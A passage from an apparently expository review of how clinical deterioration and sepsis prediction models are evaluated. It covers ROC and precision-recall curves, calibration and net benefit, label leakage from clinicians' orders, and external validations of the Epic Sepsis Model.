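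The network's AUROC was 0.663, so its predictions contained some information, and a cut-off below 2 points would have found more deteriorating patients. Albouq and Aslam blame the shortage of deteriorating examples. They also used only days on which staff had measured all six organ systems, which probably excluded many unstable patients. Another likely reason is that they trained the network to predict the score itself. When the outcome is uncertain, a network trained this way predicts something close to the average outcome, which is little change.

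### ROC and precision–recall curves

AUROC doesn't share this fault, because a model that gives everyone the same score has an AUROC of only 0.5. But AUROC doesn't change with how rare the event is. In the example above, the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% at both event rates, so its point on the ROC curve stays the same. A precision–recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity, so it shows the model's PPV dropping from 14% to 4% at the lower event rate.

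ROC and precision-recall curves can give very different impressions of the same comparison. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) compared an intensive care model with a simple decision tree that used only the latest blood pressure, lactate and dose of circulatory drugs. The model's AUROC was modestly higher than the tree's (0.940 versus 0.883), but its AUPRC was much higher (0.467 versus 0.254). Only 3.1% of the predictions were positive. With so many negatives, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 3% would barely change the ROC curve, but it would remove two-fifths of the false alerts.

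The AUPRC rises with the event rate. Hyland and colleagues therefore adjusted the precision to the event rate in their Swiss data when they tested a smaller version of their model on MIMIC-III, where 1.8% of predictions were positive.

Both areas also average over thresholds that no hospital would use. *SepsisLens* (2026), which compares sepsis models on MIMIC-IV, found that these ranking measures did not determine how the models performed once alert thresholds were set. Catching more cases could require many more false alarms. A hospital choosing between models therefore needs to see sensitivity and PPV at the threshold it intends to use.

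### Calibration and net benefit

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose it gives 200 patients a risk of 10% and 2,000 patients a risk of 1%. If it is well calibrated, about 20 patients in each group will deteriorate. If only 10 in each group do, the model still ranks the groups correctly, but its probabilities are twice the true risk. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a model that gave all 2,200 patients the average risk would be calibrated overall but useless for deciding which patients to visit.

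*Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) reviewed 48 studies and found that only 12 assessed calibration, six with a statistical test and six with a graph. One reason is that many early warning scores, like NEWS, are points totals rather than probabilities, so there is no predicted risk to compare with the observed rate.

Calibration matters most when a hospital decides at what level of risk a patient deserves a review. Net benefit makes this decision part of the measure:

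net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients, and *p* is the risk at which a review is just worth doing. A hospital that sets *p* at 10% accepts nine unnecessary reviews for every patient who needs one, so each false positive has a ninth of the weight of a true positive.

If 20 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, alerts with the same sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% find 16 of the 20 and give 98 false positives. At a *p* of 10%, the net benefit is 16/1,000 − 98/1,000 × 1/9, or 0.0051. This is equivalent to finding about five deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alerts.

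| Risk threshold *p* | False positives worth one true positive | Net benefit of alerts, per 1,000 | Net benefit of reviewing everyone, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 10.8 | −31.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 5.1 | −88.9 |
| 20% | 4 | −8.5 | −225.0 |

Having no alerts gives a net benefit of 0, so at a *p* of 20% the hospital would be better off without them. The alerts break even when *p* equals their PPV, which is 14% here. If only 0.5% of patients deteriorated, the alerts would break even at a *p* of about 4%.

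In this table the alerts stay the same while *p* changes. A decision curve changes the alert threshold along with *p*, so at a *p* of 10% the model alerts for every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more. A model that predicted twice each patient's true risk would then alert at a true risk of 5%, and its net benefit would fall even though it still ranked patients in the same order.

Choosing *p* is hard. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a paper on low blood pressure during surgery, sets a budget for false alerts instead. It states that this is not a net-benefit analysis, because the budget does not assign a value to a missed or an unnecessary warning. Net benefit also weights every false positive equally, although staff may respond more slowly after many false alarms.

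### The prediction, the stay and the event

Evaluators must decide what to count before calculating any of these measures. In the earlier example, a patient moves to intensive care at hour 40. This time, a model scores the patient's risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours, from 0 to 100, every four hours. It sends an alert when the score is 50 or above.

| Hour | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
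|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 12 | **55** | 30 | 20 | 18 | 25 | 35 | **60** | 45 |
| Transfer within 12 hours | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same ten scores look mediocre or perfect, depending on the unit:

| Unit | Cases found | Correct alerts | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | Not defined |
| Whole stay | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 32 hours |
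| Event | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 8 hours |

Counting whole stays is the most lenient method. If the score at hour 32 had been 45, the stay would still count as a success because of the alert at hour 8, even though the patient then seemed to recover for a day. Counting by event would then make the transfer a miss. Counting single predictions can be too strict, because the prediction at hour 36 counts as a miss even though staff had an alert four hours earlier.

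Researchers have not settled on one unit of analysis. Of the 48 studies that Fang and colleagues reviewed, 34 counted hospital stays, 12 counted individual sets of observations and two did both. Half of those that counted stays used one score per patient, usually the first, and most of the others used the highest. They give the example of a Google model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 for death in hospital and a study of NEWS that found 0.89 to 0.90. These figures can't be used to judge which score is better, because the Google team made one prediction at the start of each admission, whereas the NEWS team used every set of observations.

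In 2021 a team at the University of Pennsylvania published an unusually strict test of risk scores, called a simulated prospective evaluation. The team went through old ward records hour by hour, as if the software were running live, and predicted transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours. The data covered 146,446 stays and 16.75 million patient-hours at four hospitals. The team tested the scores on the most recent tenth of stays. Transfer or death followed within 24 hours in 1.6% of the hours. The team set each score's threshold to give a sensitivity of 50%.

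| Score | AUROC | AUPRC | PPV | Positive predictions per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 0.72 | 0.042 | 3.4% | 29 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.043 | 3.1% | 32 |
| NEWS | 0.60 | 0.034 | 2.0% | 50 |

Two other simple bedside scores did even worse, with PPVs of 1.5%. The team concluded that the scores might all be unsuitable for real-time use.

A PPV of 3.4% doesn't mean that nurses would make 29 visits to find one deteriorating patient, because several positive hours in a row might need only one visit, and an alert 30 hours before a transfer counts as false. But the neural network's PPV would still be low if counted by stay. It gave at least one alert in 58% of stays, while the records contained only about nine transfers or deaths per 100 stays. Even if it had caught every one, only about 15% of the stays with alerts could have been true positives.

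### circEWS, a system evaluated by its alarms

Hyland and colleagues turned their circulatory failure model into an alarm system, circEWS, and evaluated both the predictions and the alarms. They used 36,098 admissions from the Swiss HiRID data. They defined circulatory failure as lactate of at least 2 mmol/L and either mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or lower or treatment with drugs to support the circulation. Every five minutes, boosted trees use 500 summary features to estimate the risk of failure within the next 8 hours.

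If every high score set off an alarm, one patient could cause 12 an hour. circEWS therefore silences further alarms for 30 minutes after each one. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers during that time, the silencing ends early so that the system can warn of another failure.

Hyland and colleagues define event recall as the share of events with at least one alarm between 8 hours and 5 minutes beforehand, and alert precision as the share of alarms followed by an event within 8 hours. Lead time runs from the first alarm in the 8-hour window to the event. At the threshold they chose, event recall was 90.0% and alert precision was 29.6%. The system sounded an alarm about once every 16 hours per patient, or roughly one false alarm per patient per day. If every bed in the 60-bed unit in Bern were full, there would be about 90 alarms a day, 63 of them false.

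circEWS identified 81.8% of events more than two hours ahead, but the average lead time was only 2 hours 32 minutes. These figures sit awkwardly together. The average could be so low only if very few events had much longer warnings, although alarms up to 8 hours ahead counted.

Performance also varied with time since admission and type of patient. Event recall was above 95% in the first 8 hours after admission and about 83% after the first day. Alert precision was 8.1% for neurosurgical patients and 30.0% for everyone else. Doctors often keep these patients' blood pressure high to protect the brain, and local brain injury can raise their lactate, so they may meet the definition without being in shock.

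The 45,886 events came from 11,046 patients, or about four each. Staff already know that a patient whose circulation has failed once may get worse again, so they have less need of an alarm for later events. A separate result for first events would better show how much circEWS adds.

Hyland and colleagues found that the same model had an AUPRC of 0.467 when they counted individual time points and 0.630 when they counted alarms and events. The choice of what to count can also change which model looks worth using. In their 2024 paper, Yèche and colleagues used both methods to evaluate an ordinary model of circulatory failure and one trained on smoothed labels.

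| AUPRC | By time point | By alarm and event |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.390 | 0.660 |
| Smoothed labels | 0.405 | 0.764 |

Someone looking only at time points might have dismissed smoothing as hardly worth the trouble.

Event-based measures can also be misleading. If alarms are silenced for 30 minutes after each one, up to 16 alarms before a single event can all count as correct. Suppose one patient has ten alarms before a real event and ten other patients have one false alarm each. Alert precision is 50%, but staff who answered every alarm would have visited 11 patients, only one of whom was deteriorating.

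*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) avoids this by matching each event to only one alert, which would reduce the precision in this example to 5%. However, an alert can count as a success even if it comes up to two hours after the deterioration begins.

### Rewards for good timing in the PhysioNet challenge

Event recall gives the same credit for an alarm ten minutes before an event as for one six hours before. In 2019, the organisers of the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an annual open competition, tried to build timing into the score. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes how 104 teams submitted programs that made a yes-or-no prediction of sepsis for every hour in intensive care. The teams trained the programs on 40,336 public records from two hospital systems. The organisers tested them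 on 24,819 hidden records from those two systems and a third whose data the teams had never seen.

Each hourly prediction gains or loses points, known as utility. For a patient whose sepsis begins at hour 48, the rules are:

| Hour | Positive prediction | Negative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Before 36 | Small penalty | No points |
| 36 to 42 | Reward, highest at hour 42 | No points |
| 42 to 51 | Smaller reward | Growing penalty |

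For patients without sepsis, each positive prediction incurs a small penalty and each negative one scores 0. The organisers add up the points over all hours and patients, then rescale the total so that a program that never predicts sepsis gets 0 and the best possible one gets 1. Even good entries scored far below 1. *Early prediction of sepsis using gradient boosting decision trees* describes the entry that came sixth, which scored 0.332 on the full test set.

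The sizes of the rewards and penalties are a matter of judgement, and Reyna and colleagues say hospitals can adapt them. If the highest reward is 1 point and a false positive loses 0.05, one perfectly timed positive prediction offsets 20 false ones. The score also counts hourly predictions rather than alerts, so a program that predicts sepsis for 15 hours in a row collects points throughout, although staff would need only one warning.

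At the two familiar hospital systems, programs with a higher AUROC tended to have higher utility, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.84. At the unseen system, the correlation was 0.05. Reyna and colleagues take this as evidence that AUROC doesn't capture clinical usefulness. Another possible explanation is that the programs' thresholds didn't suit the new patients. The order of the programs by AUROC was nearly the same at all three systems, but their order by utility at the unseen system was unrelated to their order at the other two. If a program's scores were all higher at the unseen system, it could still rank patients well while its old threshold triggered far too many alerts.

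A model's utility can fall much more than its AUROC on held-out data. *Uncertainty-Aware Model for Reliable Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU* reports that its entry's AUROC dropped from 0.827 in cross-validation to 0.769 on 20,000 held-out records, while its utility dropped from 0.427 to 0.225. A hospital might recover some of the lost utility by resetting the threshold on its own data, without changing the model.

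### Retrospective counts and preventable outcomes

Most of these evaluations use old records in which no alerts went out. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) argue in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that counts pooled over every hour of such records are a poor guide to how many bad outcomes the alerts would prevent.

When models make one prediction per patient, counting true positives can rank them by how many outcomes they would prevent. If treatment after an alert prevents half of the outcomes, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 and a model with 80 prevents 40. The ranking is correct even if nobody knows the real fraction, but it can be wrong if one model mostly finds patients whom treatment can no longer help.

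When a model makes repeated predictions for each patient, a count of all its alerts on historical records can include some that would not have occurred in live use. An alert at hour 10, for example, may lead to treatment that changes the patient's readings and therefore the alerts from hour 11 onwards, but historical records show only what happened without the alert. Schuler and colleagues recommend counting only each patient's first alert, because the record up to that moment is the same with or without the system. The number of first alerts then estimates the workload, and the number followed by an event at any later time is an upper limit on the outcomes the alerts could prevent.

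Schuler and colleagues illustrated this with simulated patients, each a point moving along a line under a steady force and random forces. A point that travelled too far had the bad outcome. An alert triggered a push in the other direction, which failed if the point was already moving too fast. They compared the counts from records without alerts with the results of a simulated trial of 1,000 patients per arm.

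| Alert threshold | True positives, pooled | True positives, first alert | Alerts in the trial | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 289 | 702 | 907 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 324 | 348 | 495 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 98 | 152 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 13 | 24 | 27 |

The pooled count is a poor guide to the number of outcomes prevented here. It rises when the threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.4, while the number prevented falls by 88%. The first-alert count isn't a good guide either. At 0.4 it is nearly five times the number prevented, probably because many alerts came too late for the push to work. At 0.8 the trial shows 27 outcomes prevented, more than the supposed ceiling of 24 first alerts. Schuler and colleagues point out that the ceiling is only an estimate. Chance differences between the trial arms must also have played a part, since each patient has at most one alert and one outcome.

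The simulation also does not test the claim that later alerts distort the pooled count, because the alert system switched off after each patient's first alert in every evaluation. The pooled count differs from the first-alert count only because it required the outcome to follow within five time steps. The reported numbers also contain an error, since the test set is described as having 500 patients but 908 patients are reported as having a first alert.

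Schuler and colleagues then applied both methods to real data from the Advanced Alert Monitor, an hourly score for ward patients. At a risk threshold of 4%, 7.1% of pooled alerts were followed by an event within 12 hours, and 13.5% of first alerts were followed by an event at any later time. With either method, raising the threshold from 1% to 4% reduced the number of true positives and increased the PPV. No trial tested which count was closer to the number of preventable outcomes. The argument gives good reason not to treat sensitivity in old records as a forecast of benefit, but there is little evidence that first alerts are a better guide.

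Limited staff time is another reason why accuracy and benefit can diverge. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, each with a 10% chance of seeking a service unprompted and a 60% chance after an alert. Flagging the 40 people at highest risk leads to 30 requests on average. If staff can serve 40 people, it would be better to flag 60, because flagging 40 leaves ten places unused. If staff can serve only ten, and choose them at random, it is better to flag 30 so that fewer low-risk people take the places, though this raises the expected number of people served who need help only from 7.0 to 7.1.

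Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals. Staff served up to 22.8% more patients in need with a model whose AUROC was 0.806 than with one whose AUROC was 0.826, when each model used its best threshold. This can happen because AUROC covers all thresholds, but a hospital with limited staff uses only a narrow range, and the model with the lower AUROC can be better in that range. The 22.8% figure depends on the assumption that staff choose at random among the patients competing for their time, whereas a response team would probably try to see the sickest first.

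### Scores that jump between readings

A score can also be hard to use if it changes sharply from one reading to the next. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAREBench, a benchmark that measures this on six tasks from three public datasets. For every pair of predictions up to ten minutes apart, Keoliya and colleagues divide the size of the change in risk by the time between the predictions, and average the results. If a patient's risk is 0.20 at 10:00, 0.35 at 10:05 and 0.20 again at 10:10, the three pairs give 0.03, 0.03 and 0 per minute, for an average of 0.02. A lower value means a steadier score. They also count flips, the times a score crosses the alert threshold in either direction.

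| Model | Sepsis: AUROC | Sepsis: instability | Death in hospital: AUROC | Death in hospital: instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.689 | 0.049 | 0.812 | 0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.694 | 0.020 | 0.807 | 0.020 |
| Mamba | 0.614 | 0.042 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| GPT-2 | 0.656 | 0.015 | 0.760 | 0.032 |
| GPT-2, forecasting version | 0.658 | 0.0001 | 0.711 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.615 | 0.138 | 0.861 | 0.304 |

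A random forest averages many decision trees. Mamba and GPT-2 are sequence networks that the team trained on patient records. The forecasting version of GPT-2 first predicts the patient's next measurements. Qwen3-32B is a general language model with no training on the tasks. It was the best at predicting death, a task for which it also had radiology reports, but its results were the least steady on all six tasks.

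Keoliya and colleagues describe Qwen3-32B as ten times as unstable as the other models on every task, but the gap is much smaller in some of their results. For sepsis, it was less than three times as unstable as the boosted trees. For new abnormal vital signs in the emergency department, its instability was 0.156, compared with 0.103 for the forecasting version of GPT-2. Qwen3-32B dates from April 2025, so these results may not apply to newer language models or to language models trained for the task.

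A low value isn't always a good sign, because a program that gave every patient a risk of 1% at all times would be perfectly steady. The random forest came close to this when predicting death. It was fairly steady and ranked patients well, but its F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0 at the standard threshold of 0.5, so it found none of the deaths. A good score should also jump when a patient starts to bleed. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate such changes from noise, and that it tends to be worse in datasets with more frequent measurements.

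## Predictions based on what clinicians already suspect

A score may give staff no new information even when it is steady, accurate and early by the usual measures. Suppose a doctor examines a drowsy patient at 10:00 and suspects sepsis. A logistic regression adds 1.0 to its value *z* for a blood culture order and 1.5 for antibiotics, and the hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk reaches 10%.

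| Time | What happens | *z* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The doctor suspects sepsis | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 10:20 | The doctor orders a blood culture | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| 11:00 | A nurse gives the first antibiotics | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| 14:00 | A creatinine result shows organ failure, which completes the formal criteria | | |

Suppose a doctor recognises sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, and a model issues an alert at 11:00, although the patient's vital signs have not changed. If the evaluation dates onset to 14:00, it counts the alert as a correct prediction with a lead time of three hours, even though the doctor had already recognised the problem. This is an example of label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the outcome or clinicians' recognition of it. The model learns to give weight to antibiotics because patients who receive them have the sepsis label far more often than other patients.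 This is partly because many definitions of sepsis require antibiotics.

A cruder kind of leakage comes from inputs that did not exist at the time of the prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* notes that hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge. A model that uses a stay's codes to predict death during that stay may therefore be given the code for brain death. *LeakBench* (2026) cites a model for predicting hospital deaths whose AUPRC rose from 0.242 with only information valid at admission to 0.444 with later information included.

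The way developers cut up the records can also reveal the outcome to a model. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes training data in which the records of sepsis patients stop at onset, while all others run until discharge. A model can then learn that a patient coming off a ventilator won't get sepsis, because that tends to happen near the end of a stay, after the sepsis records have stopped.

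The antibiotics in the example were already in the chart at 11:00, so no check for later data would flag them. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that correct timing is necessary but not sufficient. Correct timing doesn't show that a model would work before clinicians recognise the problem.

A model can look very accurate using little more than clinicians' decisions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained networks on 42.9 million admissions using only demographic details, information from admission and the charges for the first day. A charge records that someone ordered a test, but not its result. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record. Those models could have reached the same accuracy by relying on clinicians' decisions, though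 this result doesn't prove that they did.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and its 2021 validation

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM) in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* describes it as a logistic regression built from about 405,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its 50 variables included medication orders, according to Epic's director of nursing in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Epic took its sepsis labels from billing codes. Critics quoted by MedCity News (2021) said this trained the model to find patients who would be billed for sepsis rather than patients who met the clinical criteria.

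By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis and used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
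|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases while triggering alerts in 18% of stays, and its positive predictive value was 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documents.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether the alerts could have added anything to normal care. Of the 843 patients with sepsis who had an alert, 660 received antibiotics before onset or within three hours after it. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to reach one of the other 183. These 183 are 7% of all patients with sepsis, but Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the paper as describing them as 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians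 missed.

Epic replied that the threshold was too low for doctors and nurses on the ward but suited a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients. It also said that hospitals must tune the model before use and that customers can see the full formula. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also reports Epic's argument that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients in live use.

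A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of cases, would have missed more. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it covers every threshold. The definition of sepsis explains more of the disagreement. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

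### Accuracy before the first order

The 2021 study excluded scores from after onset but kept those between a doctor's first suspicion of sepsis and the point when the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) also excluded these in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the formal criteria were met. For each stay, they used the highest score before the cut-off.

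| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

News reports often give a figure of 53% instead of 0.47. The 53% comes from *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a University of Michigan press release about the same study. It is an AUROC of 0.53, not the share of patients the model got right, and it is based on scores from before the blood culture order. These include scores from after a lactate test or antibiotics if those came first. The stricter cut-off behind the 0.47 removes more scores, because lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of sepsis cases and blood cultures in only 20%.

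The fall in the ESM's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 probably overstates the effect of leakage. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, because earlier predictions are harder and use less data. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the ESM, so only about 0.06 of the ESM's fall can be attributed to its use of orders.

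Taking each patient's highest score also tends to give higher values to patients with longer records. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, enough time for about 15 scores at one every 20 minutes. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, enough for about 258 scores, all of which apparently counted. If the scores were independent random numbers, the highest of 258 would exceed the highest of 15 in 94.5% of pairs, giving an AUROC of about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much weaker, but it may explain how the AUROC fell below 0.5.

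Long stays produce more false alarms in practice, though, and the result is still bad for a hospital. Of the patients who had an alert before any of the four orders, 5% later developed sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% rate among all patients.

### Late alerts in two emergency departments

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the original model in live use at two county emergency departments in Houston. Of 145,885 encounters in 2023, 7,183 had an alert and 5,433 met a version of the Sepsis-3 criteria. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The alert appeared only when someone opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6, so some of the delay may have come from the time staff took to open the chart rather than from the model.

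Ostermayer and colleagues report a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. The sensitivity is 550 cases out of 3,730, a total that excludes 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came outside the six hours. Including them would lower the sensitivity to 10.1%. They also report that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before onset, which conflicts with the 550. With either count, the alerts gave early warning for only a minority of patients. The alerts may also have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis.

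### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. It uses boosted trees and takes its labels from the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes company documents showing that it also relies less on antibiotic orders. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

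The best comparison of the original and revised models is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested both on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The original model had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the revised model had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers moved the cut-off time for predictions from the onset of sepsis to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the revised model's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each system, so it seems to depend much less on those orders.

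The revised model still depends partly on staff acting first. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no complete blood count, a routine blood test. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases were excluded from the evaluation because they met the sepsis criteria before the model had a usable score. The labels also counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually had a culture and antibiotics. If everyone missed a patient's sepsis, the patient counted as a negative and an alert would have counted as false, even though hospitals most want alerts for such patients.

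Dutta and colleagues applied Kamran's method to their silent test at Mass General Brigham and concluded that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinical recognition. For cultures and antibiotics, this result was almost guaranteed, because they dated Sepsis-3 onset to whichever of the two came first and so had already excluded nearly all the scores that the new cut-off would remove. The same applies to their Adult Sepsis Event definition. SEP-1 onset doesn't depend on an order for cultures or antibiotics, and the AUROC did fall slightly under that definition.

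The lactate cut-off is a better test, and it reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. But the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests the cut-off also changed the mix of patients. If it left mainly people who had a lactate test, sepsis would be more common among them, and fewer of the patients without sepsis would be easy to identify.

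A hospital that skips local training may also get less from the revised model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the untrained version silently at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, but averaged 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they compared patients at the same hour after admission and looked eight hours ahead. Part of the difference is probably because 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Giving higher scores early in a stay improves a model's results in many evaluations, but not when all the patients being compared have been in hospital equally long.

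### When staff behaviour is a useful signal

The case against leakage holds only if the person who receives the alert already knows what the model has detected, and on a ward they often don't. A nurse may check a patient every half hour out of worry while the responsible doctor is in theatre, or a doctor may order a blood culture at the end of a shift and leave the decision about antibiotics to a colleague. A model that combines records of these actions can inform someone who hasn't yet acted. CONCERN, a model based on nurses' documentation, was designed to use this kind of signal.

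After Kamran's study appeared, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% comes from a before-and-after study, which Dutta and colleagues consider prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and may have included more mild cases after the alerts began. Stronger support comes from a randomised study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where emergency patients received antibiotics sooner if their clinicians could see Epic's warnings. The warnings went to doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and a pharmacist can speed up a drug that a doctor has already decided to give.

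Many patients are also untreated when their scores rise. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) studied 622 patients at Loyola University Medical Center who had deteriorated around or after the time an earlier version of eCART put them in the top 5% of risk. Doctors read the charts and decided which treatments each patient had needed to survive.

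| Treatment | Patients who needed it | Had not received it in the 48 hours before the high score |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for abnormal heart rhythm | 111 | 23% |
| Antibiotics and other antimicrobials | 300 | 33% |
| Diuretics | 93 | 43% |
| Rapid intravenous fluids | 231 | 61% |
| Transfusion | 60 | 70% |
| Drugs to support the circulation | 49 | 92% |

The figures show that an alert can come before treatment, but a doctor might already have suspected deterioration by then and ordered tests or started watching the patient closely. The reviewers also knew how each case turned out, and they didn't judge when each treatment should have started. A patient who needed circulatory drugs ten hours after the score rose may not have needed them any earlier.

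The sample also leaves out false alarms. Of the 3,995 high scores reviewed at four health systems, 1,515 (38%) did not correspond to a true deterioration. Two of the researchers receive royalties from eCART, and one is an employee and part-owner of the company that sells it.

In 573 of the 3,766 sepsis cases in Kamran's data, the patient met the criteria before staff had placed any of the four orders, and 228 of these patients never had any of those orders. These 573 cases matter more for early warning because an alert before the patient met the criteria could not have relied on the orders.

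### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to end the evaluation at the first sign of treatment, but the result depends on which sign is used. For the original ESM, the AUROC was 0.49 before the first test order (a culture or lactate) and 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids). The earlier cut-off tests whether the model can alert clinicians before they suspect a problem. The later one also counts alerts that might prompt clinicians who already suspect a problem to start treatment, so it suits a hospital that sends alerts to pharmacists or a response team.

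Either cut-off can come too late, because a doctor may suspect sepsis for an hour before ordering anything, or too early, because doctors order lactate tests and fluids for many other reasons. Both cut-offs also shorten the records of patients with sepsis, so evaluators need to compare these patients with others over similar periods, or they will reintroduce the problem of the highest score.

Developers can instead remove treatments from the inputs. Before the sepsis criteria were met, Kamran's model without orders had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the ESM, so the loss of accuracy was small. The loss could be greater for patients already under treatment. If a drug is keeping a patient's blood pressure normal, a model without the drug among its inputs may underestimate the patient's risk.

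Removing treatments from a model's inputs doesn't remove all traces of them. Pulick and colleagues excluded treatments from the inputs of models that predict which treatments a patient needs, but kept a blood-clotting test whose results change when a patient receives heparin, an anticoagulant. For anticoagulants, the average AUROC was 0.660 among all patients and 0.585 among those not yet treated. Some of this gap may arise because untreated patients are harder to diagnose. Masks and measurement times can also reflect clinicians' suspicions, but removing them too would discard much of the signal that makes a ward model accurate.

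Late entries, such as diagnosis codes added after discharge, are a separate problem. Researchers can solve it by replaying the record in the order staff saw it or by running the model silently on live data. A replay requires a log of when staff made or changed each entry, which MIMIC lacks for its diagnosis codes. A silent trial doesn't need this log, but it takes months. Neither method would change the example at the start of this section, because the culture order and the antibiotics were visible at the time.

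For predicting death, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) uses only inputs from the first 48 hours in intensive care, so that comfort-care orders and the withdrawal of treatment near the end of a stay don't reveal the outcome. This only partly solves the problem, since staff may withdraw treatment at hour 30. The restriction also limits the evaluation to one early prediction, leaving out the later ones a ward system would have to make.

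### The same patient in training and test data

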